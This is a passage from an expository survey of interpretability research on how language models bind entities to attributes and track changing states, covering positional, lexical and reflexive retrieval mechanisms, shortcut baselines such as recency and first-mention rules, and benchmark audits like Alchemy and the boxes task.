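- Finding a matching letter: 1 − cos(ω − nθ), where ω is 2π divided by the size of the alphabet.

Here θ is the angle by which the model's position encoding rotates with each step along the text, and it can differ between the two mechanisms. With the values the paper takes from its trained models, lengthening the text from 10 to 100 tokens lowers the limit for finding a place from about 0.20 to 0.002. The limit for finding a letter falls only from about 0.27 to 0.13.

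The models that Urrutia and colleagues trained behaved similarly. The letter model stayed above 90% on texts of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the number model barely worked beyond the lengths it had trained on. They also tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without letting them reason before answering. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task.

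Content matching therefore also gets worse with length, so a drop in accuracy on long lists is not enough to show that a model was using position. People outside the developer also cannot tell what counts as a long list for a released model, because they do not know which lengths its training covered.

Passing the test is even weaker evidence, because many order rules work at any length. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small GPT-2 model on chains of sums such as "a=1+4, b=a+2, c=b+3". The equations always came in the order needed to solve them. The model scored 100% on chains of up to five steps, the longest in its training, then 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Yet the model never had to check which variable an equation used, because that was always the one just calculated. When trained on shuffled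 equations instead, it scored only about 40% on five steps.

Adding people would not expose the shortcut in Version B either, because the rule "take the second city after the name" works as well with twenty people as with three. Longer lists can expose only rules that depend on a position in the whole list.

### Shuffling, filler and changing the question

Shuffling is the most direct control because it removes the regularity. It has to be done independently for each entity and each list, and independently of the question. It doesn't always lower scores. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of statements about who is in front of or behind whom. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, so those models evidently didn't depend much on the order of the statements. Rewriting the statements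 as well lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. When the same study added distractors, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of questions and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. A shuffling test should therefore compare the model's answer to each question with its answer to the shuffled version.

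Filler text is a weaker control. *Legible Failures* puts 64 random tokens between its list of entities and the question, which tests whether a model can retrieve a pairing from further back but doesn't change the order of the entities. Filler inside a sentence would disrupt a rule such as "take the eighth word after the name", but not "take the second city after the name", unless the filler contained cities. Filler is mainly useful for varying the length of a text independently of the number of entities in it.

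The question should also vary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask about each of the three words in a group, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the last one. Asking only about the last word would also leave out the harder direction of retrieval, from a later word to an earlier one. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the last word of a group can include information about the earlier words, but those at the first word can't include information about the later ones.

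When every fact in a text has the same relation, a model can find a fact by its place in the list alone, so changing the relation from one text to the next does not remove the shortcut. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) uses texts that each list four facts under a single relation, such as what four people eat or which animals they own. Models answered at least 97.5% of questions correctly for every relation. The paper also estimates vectors for the difference between one place in the list and another. Once rescaled, the vectors from the "eats" texts performed within five points of each relation's own vectors. A test of whether a model also uses the relation should give each person several facts in the same text, in an order that varies from person to person.

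## Do language models retrieve by position, and is that a shortcut?

The small transformer that Buzeta and colleagues trained matched items in its two lists by position. Large pretrained models were trained on far more varied text and might not do the same, so since 2023 several research groups have examined their internals. The experiments all show that order of mention matters a great deal, but they differ on how much of retrieval it explains. It is also unclear whether using order counts as a shortcut, since a model that finds Ben's city by looking up "the second person mentioned" has still found the right city for Ben.

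### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives each pair in a text an abstract label, called a binding ID, and stores a copy with each member of the pair. To answer a question about Ben's country, the model would find the country whose label matches the one on "Ben". In their formal description, the label is a number that depends only on the pair's place in the list, 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

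They tested two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that the activations at a word contain only the word and its label, so activations saved from the same place in another text can replace them. This worked for countries, names, and a name and its country together. When both were replaced, the model gave the new country for the new name, and its answers were split almost evenly when the question used the old name.

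The second prediction, position independence, is that moving a word should make no difference as long as its label moves with it. The models use rotary position embeddings, which bring in position only when the model compares two tokens and don't store it in the activations. An experimenter can therefore change a word's apparent position without changing anything else. Feng and Steinhardt gradually slid the two names past each other until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. The answers hardly changed. Moving a country later raised its score no matter whom the question was about, so they treated this as a general bias and corrected for it.

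Order can still matter despite position independence. Feng and Steinhardt froze the activations before moving them, so the labels were already in place. The test shows that the model doesn't rely on a word's location when it answers. It doesn't show how the word got its label, so a model that used a label meaning "first pair" would also pass.

Their next experiment suggests that the labels do depend on order. They averaged the difference between second-pair and first-pair countries over 500 samples, which cancels out the individual countries and leaves whatever generally distinguishes second pairs from first pairs. As in the three-term texts, using this difference to swap the labels on the two countries switched nearly all the answers, and swapping the labels on the names as well switched them back. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

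Feng and Steinhardt also found that labels have to be far enough apart. When they gave two pairs artificial labels that were close together, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored near chance (50%). It was consistently accurate when the labels were far apart.

Binding IDs didn't explain every task. In one, a model read the lines "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" and had to classify a film review by giving the right letter. Feng and Steinhardt copied in activations from a text with the letters exchanged, but only at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it. These tokens and their place in the list are the same in both texts, so if the model were matching binding IDs, its answers shouldn't have changed, but they switched almost completely. The model had apparently stored the letter together with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

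### An index of order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 texts listing seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They recorded the activations at the box's letter in the question and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned them. They call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

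They then shifted the activations for Box Z, the first box, along this direction in six equal steps. In one text, the model's answer changed from the coffee to the stone, the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat. At every step except the third, the answer had moved as many places down the list as the number of steps taken.

When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, a box's value on this direction still correlated strongly with its order in the list and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The direction therefore does not simply record how many tokens came before the box.

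Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts so that nothing was in any box, for example "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around". The order values of each object and its former box still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. They concluded that the direction primarily encodes order, not the binding relation. The experiment shows that two words can have matching order values even when the text doesn't put one in the other. It doesn't show that the model would wrongly say that Box Z contains the coffee, because it measured correlations, not answers.

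According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a common finding is that language models rely on order, independent of content, to bind. The paper summarises the usual account, in which order information forms at the entity words in the intermediate layers, then moves to the end of the text, where the model uses it to retrieve the answer.

### Three routes to the same word

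Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account on longer lists and found it incomplete. They distinguish three mechanisms, which all give the same answer on an ordinary text. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves.

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food from the fourth group.
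- The lexical mechanism keeps the word "Tim" and retrieves the food from whichever group contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism keeps a pointer to the word "tea" itself and follows it.

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who loves tea?" The activations at "Tim" can't record that tea comes next, but those at "tea" can hold a pointer to Tim. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve this pointer from the earlier "tea" and follow it to the answer.

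To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired this text with a second one: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copied the model's activations at the last token of the second text into its run on the first, just before the layer where it retrieves the answer. What the model then says about Tim depends on what those activations contain:

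| What the copied activations contain | Content from the second text | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the group | Second | jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing used for retrieval | None | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied activations might contain the finished answer and not a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which doesn't occur in the first. The model didn't answer "cod", as expected if the activations contained only a pointer, since the first text has no cod to point to. When they copied the activations one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod", so it can name a food that is missing from the first text.

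The main experiment used nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did the same two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models did all ten. The lists had up to 20 groups. When the copied position was the first or last of 20, it almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. There, the reflexive mechanism took over if the answer came first in its group, as in "Who loves tea?", and the lexical mechanism took over if it came last. For answers in the middle of a three-word group, the model used both.

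The 20% figure understates how often position affected the answer, because it counts only answers from exactly the group that the positional mechanism picked out. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from nearby groups. For example, when the copied position was ten, the model might answer with the word from group nine or eleven.

The intervention also makes the mechanisms point to different words, which they don't do on ordinary text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position point to the same word as the stronger of the other two mechanisms, the model consistently gave that word. The 20% therefore measures how often the model follows position when the mechanisms conflict in the middle of a long list, not how often it relies on position without the intervention.

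### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] · 1(i = i_R)

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. In the example, they are 2, 1 and 3.

The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. Its width is σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ, where n is the number of groups and α, β and γ are fitted. The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of only one group, because an indicator such as 1(i = i_L) is one for that group and zero for the others. Their weights can vary across the list, while the positional term has the same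 weight throughout. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. For each one, Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the language model's output over 150 interventions. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and kept 15% for the final test. The table gives the results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the music task, measured by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

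| Terms in the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

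The full formula averages 0.95. Exact position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group and scores nothing when the model favors another.

But this comparison understates the importance of position. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve, without adding the other two mechanisms, raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, so much of the older account's error comes from assuming that position is precise. The 0.44 is also specific to this model and task. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, exact position averaged 0.55, about the same as equal probabilities, and position had more influence in larger Qwen models.

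The formula leaves out some interactions. In the Gemma model, the lexical signal was stronger when the group it picked out was close to the positional signal's group, and weaker when that group was close to the reflexive signal's group. Adding the terms still fits well.

### Filler and longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, with up to 500 tokens in each gap. At first, the mixture of mechanisms in the small Gemma model stayed much the same, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional mechanism gained a little influence but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss information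 in the middle of long texts.

Position is imprecise in the middle of a list, and this depends more on the number of groups than on the number of tokens. When lists of 3 to 19 groups were padded to the length of a 20-group list, position still worked better on the lists with fewer groups.

The models also relied on position when the other mechanisms had no match. In one variant, the question in the second text named somebody who wasn't in the first, so the copied name matched no group. The models then answered from groups around the copied position.

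### Why short lists hid the other mechanisms

Tests like Feng and Steinhardt's, which have two or three groups and ask only about the last word in each, favour retrieval by position in several ways.

A list of two or three groups has at most one middle group, and that group is next to both ends. Position is most precise in lists this short, so the model can retrieve the right group using little else.

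Short lists also can't separate the three mechanisms. The test needs at least four groups, so that each mechanism leads to a different wrong answer and the original answer is still available. With two groups, an intervention can only change the answer to the other group's word.

Asking only about the last word hides the effect of the reflexive mechanism. In the table above, removing this mechanism lowers the similarity from 0.94 to 0.92 when the answer is last, but from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer is first.

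Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many texts, which makes the other mechanisms even harder to see. Averaging cancels out anything specific to one name or country, including the lexical and reflexive signals, which are both specific to a word. Their results are sound evidence that a label based on order can determine the answer in a two-pair text, but they don't rule out other ways for the model to find it.

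### Counting facts

The more recent paper *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* gives a better idea of what the model is counting. It describes the activations at the end of a question as the sum of two parts. One depends on the text, and the other, called an "address", depends only on whether the question is about the first fact, the second, and so on. If this is right, the difference between two addresses, averaged over some texts, should move the answer from one fact to the other in any other text. Suppose a list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth. Adding the second address minus the first to the activations at the end of a question about what Petra eats should produce the answer "amaranth".

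On lists of four facts with new names and foods, this worked in 84.1% of cases for a Qwen model, 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama. Random directions almost never worked. The address explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama, while a person's place in the list of names explained none. Other signals could account for the remaining variation, which is largest in Gemma.

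One experiment separates the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear. Dave eats the plum.", Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. In all three models, the activations for such texts were closer to the address matching the fact's place than to the one matching the name's place in at least 96% of cases. Filler sentences similarly separated order from distance. In Qwen, the edit led to the fact at the right place in the order 72 percentage points more often than to the fact at the right distance.

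The addresses also get closer together as the list goes on. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 13% to 44% of the distance between the first two, depending on the model. The edits also became less reliable as lists got longer. In Qwen, they worked 75.6% of the time with four facts, 50.4% with six and 33.7% with eight. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model confuses labels that are close together, and it may be why position is imprecise in the middle of a long list.

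### How models acquire the index

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* examines where the index comes from, using published training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens, switching the question from one person to another changed the activations in the same way whichever person the text mentioned first. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the order of the facts mostly reversed the change. At that point the model answered only half of the four-fact questions correctly, so it had started to organise questions by order before it could answer them reliably.

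*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a study from November 2026, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in place of words and pairings that changed from text to text. To test for binding IDs, the study replaced the average activations for questions about the first pair with those for questions about the second, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer flipped to the other pair's attribute.

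The flip rate was 100% when any word could be an entity or an attribute. It fell to 44% when every word in the training data had only one of these roles, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five words. It was at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. The study concludes that varied data encourages a model to develop general labels. Most templated tests also have one list for names and another for attributes, but pretrained models have met words in all kinds of roles, so a fixed-role template at test time doesn't undo what they have learned. The 44% may overstate the effect of fixed roles. In the study's main task, the flip rates for fixed roles came from texts in which words had exchanged their roles. If this was also true of the binding task, the low rate partly reflects the network's difficulty with words in unfamiliar roles.

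The flip rate was also 100% in a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without the attention mechanism that transformers use to compare words. The study takes this as evidence that architecture matters less than data. The result also shows that a perfect flip rate implies little about longer lists. The network's 16 input positions hold at most seven pairs and a question, and every text in the experiment had just two pairs. With two pairs, a network needs only a label for "first" and a label for "second".

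### Is a shared index a link or a shortcut?

The argument for calling the label a link is that it does what binding is supposed to do. If "Ann" and "pie" have the same label and no other word does, the model has represented which food belongs to Ann and can retrieve it, even though the label comes from order. Similarly, a cloakroom ticket connects a coat to its owner even though its number depends only on order of arrival.

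The question "What does Ann love?" also doesn't give Ann's position. The model can only learn that she is second by finding her in the text, so positional retrieval depends on matching the name. By contrast, the rule "take the second city after the name" ignores the words that state the relation. And the index works with names and foods that weren't used to estimate it, as a general way of linking things should.

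Matching items by their order is sometimes the correct way to read a text. One of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks says that two people live in the capital cities of two countries "respectively". Only the order connects each person to a country, so a reader has to match the first person with the first country and the second with the second. Labels from these texts worked almost as well in ordinary statements as those statements' own labels (87% against 88%).

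Retrieval by position may be a shortcut because order and meaning coincide in nearly all of these texts. If every sentence contains one name and one food, the second name always goes with the second food. A model could count names and foods separately and match the numbers, without representing that anyone loves any food. Such counting would produce the matching order values that Dai and colleagues found for unrelated boxes and objects.

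An index of order also becomes less reliable as lists grow, so a perfect score on three groups could be misleading about performance on thirty. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs small models can handle before their recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. OPT-1.3B, an older open model, reached that point at about 38 pairs. Across eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, this capacity rose with model size to the power 0.82, so doubling the size multiplied capacity by about 1.8. These models are far from the strongest, but the results show that recall of simple pairs can decline gradually as the number of pairs grows.

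However, a decline with length doesn't show whether the index is a link. A link that becomes unreliable at thirty items may still be a link at three, and retrieval by content has limits too. Reordering whole sentences doesn't show this either, because the model can renumber the facts in their new order and answer correctly whether or not the index is a link.

The two readings make different predictions when an attribute's place among the attributes differs from its entity's place among the entities. If the model counts names and foods separately, it should answer with the food whose number matches the name's. If the food gets its index from the statement that connects it to a person, the model should answer with the food that the statement gives for that person. In the sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, Carol is the third person and the plum is the third food, so separate counting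 predicts "plum", but the text says that Carol eats the pear. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, all three models answered at least 99.9% of such questions correctly. Edits based on an index of three for Carol never produced the intended food. Edits based on an index of two produced it in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama.

This is good evidence against separate counting in these models, so I would not call positional retrieval a shortcut merely because it uses order.

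Showing binding in the full sense would take more evidence, because each food in these texts is still in the same sentence as its eater, and an index that only numbered sentences would also give the right answer. A stricter test would add a food that the person doesn't eat to the same sentence, so that only the relation distinguishes the two foods, as in "Carol eats the pear and has never tried the plum."

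Texts with two facts per person come closer to this. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* uses sets of four short sentences in which, for example, Alice eats an apple and carries a pear while Bob eats a plum and carries a peach. After the facts were reordered, edits based on the old order switched Qwen's answer to the other person's food in only 9.0% of cases, while edits based on the new order did so in 69.7%. Each fact evidently has its own index, so the model has to use both the person and the verb to find the right one. Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a grid with separate indices for entities and relations. The results for Llama are much weaker. Edits meant to switch between eating and carrying almost never worked, and even copying in the model's own activations for the other question worked only 11.8% of the time.

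Wrong answers can also help identify the mechanism. If an imprecise position caused an error, the answer should tend to come from a neighbouring group, whereas a failure to match the name gives no particular reason to expect a neighbour. A test that records only whether each answer is right loses this information.

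## When is the latest or the first mention enough?

A solver can use order without tracking who came second or third. If the answer is always the last city in the text, the solver can return that city and ignore the rest. This is a recency rule, which picks the last word of the right type. A similar rule picks the first such word.

In a fixed list, the score depends only on which entities the questions concern. The last instrument in Version A is Cleo's harp, so the recency rule is right about Cleo and wrong about Ana and Ben. It scores 1/n if the questions cover all n people equally often, and 100% if they always concern the last one. (Questions about the ends of a list are also easier for a model that does keep an index, because its positional signals are strongest there.)

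Updates in a text create more ways for these rules to give the right answer. Suppose Version A goes on, "Ben moves to Quito." If the question is where Ben lives, the last city in the text is right. If the question is about Ana or Cleo, the first city given for that person is right, because neither has moved. The table adds a third rule, which is to choose the last city given for the person in the question. A solver using this rule has to match cities to people, but doesn't have to work out how each city relates to the person.

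| Text | Question about | Last city in the text | Person's first city | Person's last city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Each person equally often | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| No updates | Always the last person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben moves | Always Ben | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ben moves | Each person equally often | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Ben moves, then "Ben misses Lima" | Always Ben | 0% | 0% | 0% |

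Copying the first value works better when a text has many entities and few updates. For example, if a text has seven people and three moves, and the person who moves is picked at random each time, then on average (6/7)³, or 63%, of the people still live in the first place listed for them.

### A first-line rule that appeared during training

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) found that a small transformer learned a first-mention rule. Each training text had 16 lines such as "k = 2" or "j = k", followed by a query for the value of one variable. The model had to follow a chain of up to four assignments back to a digit and ignore the other chains. The generator favoured long chains, and the digit that starts a long chain tends to be near the top of the text.

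At first the model learned only to answer with a digit, which gave it about 12% accuracy. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, when the model began to answer with the digit on the first line or sometimes the second. Splitting accuracy by the answer's line exposed this rule, because the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Without the split, the 56% could have looked like partial success at following chains. The model learned to follow them much later, and its accuracy then passed 99.9%.

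The finished model kept the rule and added to it. Interchange interventions showed that when the answer to a longer chain was on line 1, an early layer moved its digit almost directly to the end of the text. For answers on other lines, the information mostly moved along the chain.

### The Alchemy audit

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gives the clearest audit of first-mention rules. It re-examines a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas, which trained a probe on the activations of two earlier language models, T5 and BART. The models read texts from the Alchemy dataset, which describe seven beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions such as pouring one beaker into another. The probe predicted the state of each beaker after each instruction and was right about 75% to 76% of the time.

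An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most don't change. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the states the probe had to predict matched the initial state. A solver that always copied the first description would score 62.7%.

Empty beakers made up 32.4% of the states. Some of these had been empty from the start and so were also unchanged, but beakers that had begun with liquid and were now empty made up 24.9% of all states. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is often enough to determine the answer, whatever the beaker held before. Together, unchanged and empty beakers made up 87.6% of the data. The probe scored 86.8% on these trivial cases and 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%.

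These figures imply an overall score of 76.4%, of which the non-trivial cases contribute 0.4 points. A solver that got every trivial case right and every other case wrong would score about 11 points higher than the probe. Kim and Schuster don't conclude that the models couldn't track changes, because the test itself may have caused the failures. For instance, Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix.

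Two other experiments in the 2021 study had related problems. One used text-based games in which some facts never varied, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Giving the most common answer from the training data scored 88.5%, while the probe scored 96.9%. The probe still made 73% fewer errors than this baseline, so the problem is less serious here than in the Alchemy experiment.

The other experiment transplanted the model's activations for a beaker from one text into another, and the model then behaved as if the beaker's state had changed. But the activations always came from a text in which the beaker had just been drained, so they may have carried only the effect of the word "drain", not a general record of the beaker's contents.

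### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster drew four requirements from this audit:

1. The states shouldn't follow patterns that are common in a model's training data, such as eggs ending up in a bowl.
2. No single word or phrase should reveal a state without the preceding text, as "drain" does.
3. Any worked examples or training texts should share few words with the test.
4. A model shouldn't be able to answer by copying the pattern of an example and filling in new words.

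Their own test describes seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects, and then gives 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. No operation empties a box without naming its contents. There is a question about every box at the start and after every operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per text. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right objects.

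In one example, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass moves to Box 4 and a guitar arrives from Box 2, leaving the knife and the guitar in Box 6. Copying the initial state gives the glass and the knife, and taking the most recent object gives only the guitar, so both rules give the wrong answer.

The baseline is a partial solver that picks zero to three objects at random from those that appear in the same clauses as the box. Here its candidates are the glass, the knife and the guitar. If it picks each number of objects equally often, it is right one time in 12. A guesser choosing the same way among all 13 objects in the text would be right one time in 312, so beating that guesser would show little more than an ability to find the clauses about Box 6.

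### Results by number of operations

Kim and Schuster split accuracy by the number of operations on the queried box and by whether its final contents differed from its initial contents. Few operations affect any one box, so an average over all the questions would have hidden the main result.

Scoring boxes separately by whether their contents matched the initial state distinguished models that copied that state from models that tracked changes. Two Flan-T5 models did well on the boxes that matched and were nearly always wrong on the rest. GPT-3 davinci also mostly repeated the initial state, but less accurately as operations accumulated. Only GPT-3.5 text-davinci-003 consistently beat the baseline on changed boxes, and it was still right more than 25% of the time after seven operations. GPT-4 did considerably better, but its accuracy also fell with each operation. These models are old, but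 reporting only an average could hide the same difference in a modern test.

Three variants tested other explanations of the GPT-3.5 result. In one, AltForms, the worked examples in the prompt put rare objects such as a furby in "Container A", while the test questions used boxes, common objects and different verbs. The examples and questions shared only the words "the" and "into". Accuracy fell slightly once more than two operations affected a box, so the model wasn't mainly copying a sentence and filling in its slots.

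MoveContents adds operations that don't name the objects. In one text, Box 2 contains the tea, and then the contents of Box 2 move to Box 6. The tea never appears in the same clause as Box 6, so a solver can't find it by collecting only the objects mentioned with Box 6 and must track what was in Box 2.

In AmbiRef, objects are described with adjectives, as in "the blue guitar", but an operation may drop the adjective if the box holds only one object of that kind. One text has a red guitar in Box 0 and a blue guitar in Box 2, and then says "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6." The right answer for Box 6 includes the blue guitar. If earlier operations had replaced the blue guitar in Box 2 with the red one, the same sentence would have referred to the red guitar. The meaning of "the guitar" depends on what is in the box at that moment, so a solver can't work it out from the latest sentence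 alone.

GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on both of these variants, but its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as operations accumulated.

Kim and Schuster also trained T5 on the task. It became nearly perfect on new texts of the same kind. When trained on texts with at most two operations, it was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences, but when those training texts also differed in wording, it no longer beat the baseline. With MoveContents and AmbiRef, nearly all its errors involved the context-dependent operations, even though it had trained on them.

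### Do models update a stored state?

A person following the boxes might picture their contents and update the picture after each sentence. Two studies from 2026 looked for a similar process inside language models and found that the models instead mostly work out the answer when asked.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* used probes to read CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word before its answer. If the model had kept a full record of where the objects were, these activations should have revealed every object's location. Probes for location were right less than 30% of the time on objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were almost 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. That accuracy overstates how well they identified the box's contents, since only 57% of the objects they placed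 in the box were there. Still, the contrast suggests that the model gathers information about one box once the question has specified it.

The model didn't seem to apply the operations one by one at that point either. If it had, the box's earlier states should have been easiest to read in earlier layers and its final state in later ones. The probes showed no such sequence, and Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

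Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how four Gemma and Llama models handle a simpler change. The text puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then swaps the contents of R and S. A model could update its record of both boxes at the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and answer a question about R by retrieving whatever the text first put in S.

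Oh and Demberg write the redirection as a function ρ on the boxes' original indices. If the swap concerns boxes i and j, then ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i and ρ(k) = k for every other box k. To answer a question about any box b, the model retrieves the object whose original index is ρ(b).

Interchange interventions favoured redirection. Copying activations at the end of the swap sentence had a limited effect, mainly on the answer for one box. Copying them at the position just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The sock's information went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through a revised record for Box R. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads, which move information between words, were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

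The main experiments use only one swap, so they don't show how a model combines several changes to the same box. The evidence also comes from open-weight models that answer immediately, whereas a model that reasons in writing can record each new state and read it back.

### Failures that this predicts

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that models handle "remove" in a fragile way. When a text says the jar was removed from Box 2, the model marks the word "jar", which makes "jar" a less likely answer for any box. Erasing the mark at the object's word made the model name the object again, but erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not.

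In the original boxes task, a model can treat "remove the jar from Box 2" as "the jar is gone" and still answer correctly, because no object is ever in two boxes. Kim and Schuster designed the task to exclude shortcuts, and researchers found this one only when they looked at how models removed objects.

The study then added 300 texts of each of three new kinds, on which the method should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

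| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first case is the least fair test, because its instruction makes no sense and a reader might suspect a mistake. The second is better evidence, because its instruction is valid and is about a different box. In the third, the larger model almost always answered according to the later "put", so it can use operation order at least in this simple case. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of failures of the first two kinds, but in only 24% and 50% of failures of the third kind.

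If a model works out the answer only when asked, outdated values stay available alongside the current one and can interfere with it. This interference should get worse as updates accumulate.

### When earlier values win

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with lists that repeatedly update up to 46 categories. For example, the category "landform" might take the values moraine, plain, valley and finally dune. At the end, the model must give the latest value of each category. The categories have separate vocabularies, so a model could score 100% on a list of any length by answering with the last word of the right type.

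The models didn't follow this rule. Their accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and many medium-sized models scored near zero at 400 updates per category. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were usually values from shortly before the last one. So a model can score poorly even when a recency shortcut is available.

Telling the models to forget earlier values hardly helped, and their wrong answers tended to be values from just before the instruction. Inserting a made-up exchange, in which an assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values, helped much more. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

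*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same lists. With three values per category, average accuracy was 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better overall on first values, but the gap varied. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, GPT-5 scored 186 for first values and 99 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170.

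Both tests ask about many categories at once, which is difficult in itself. On Wang and Sun's lists, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked for two categories but scored below 5% when asked for all 46, with lists of the same length.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by repeatedly updating one variable among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on equally long texts without updates, so length alone didn't cause its 333 errors on texts with updates. Of these errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. With brief reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly even with 256 old values, while GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of the 36.

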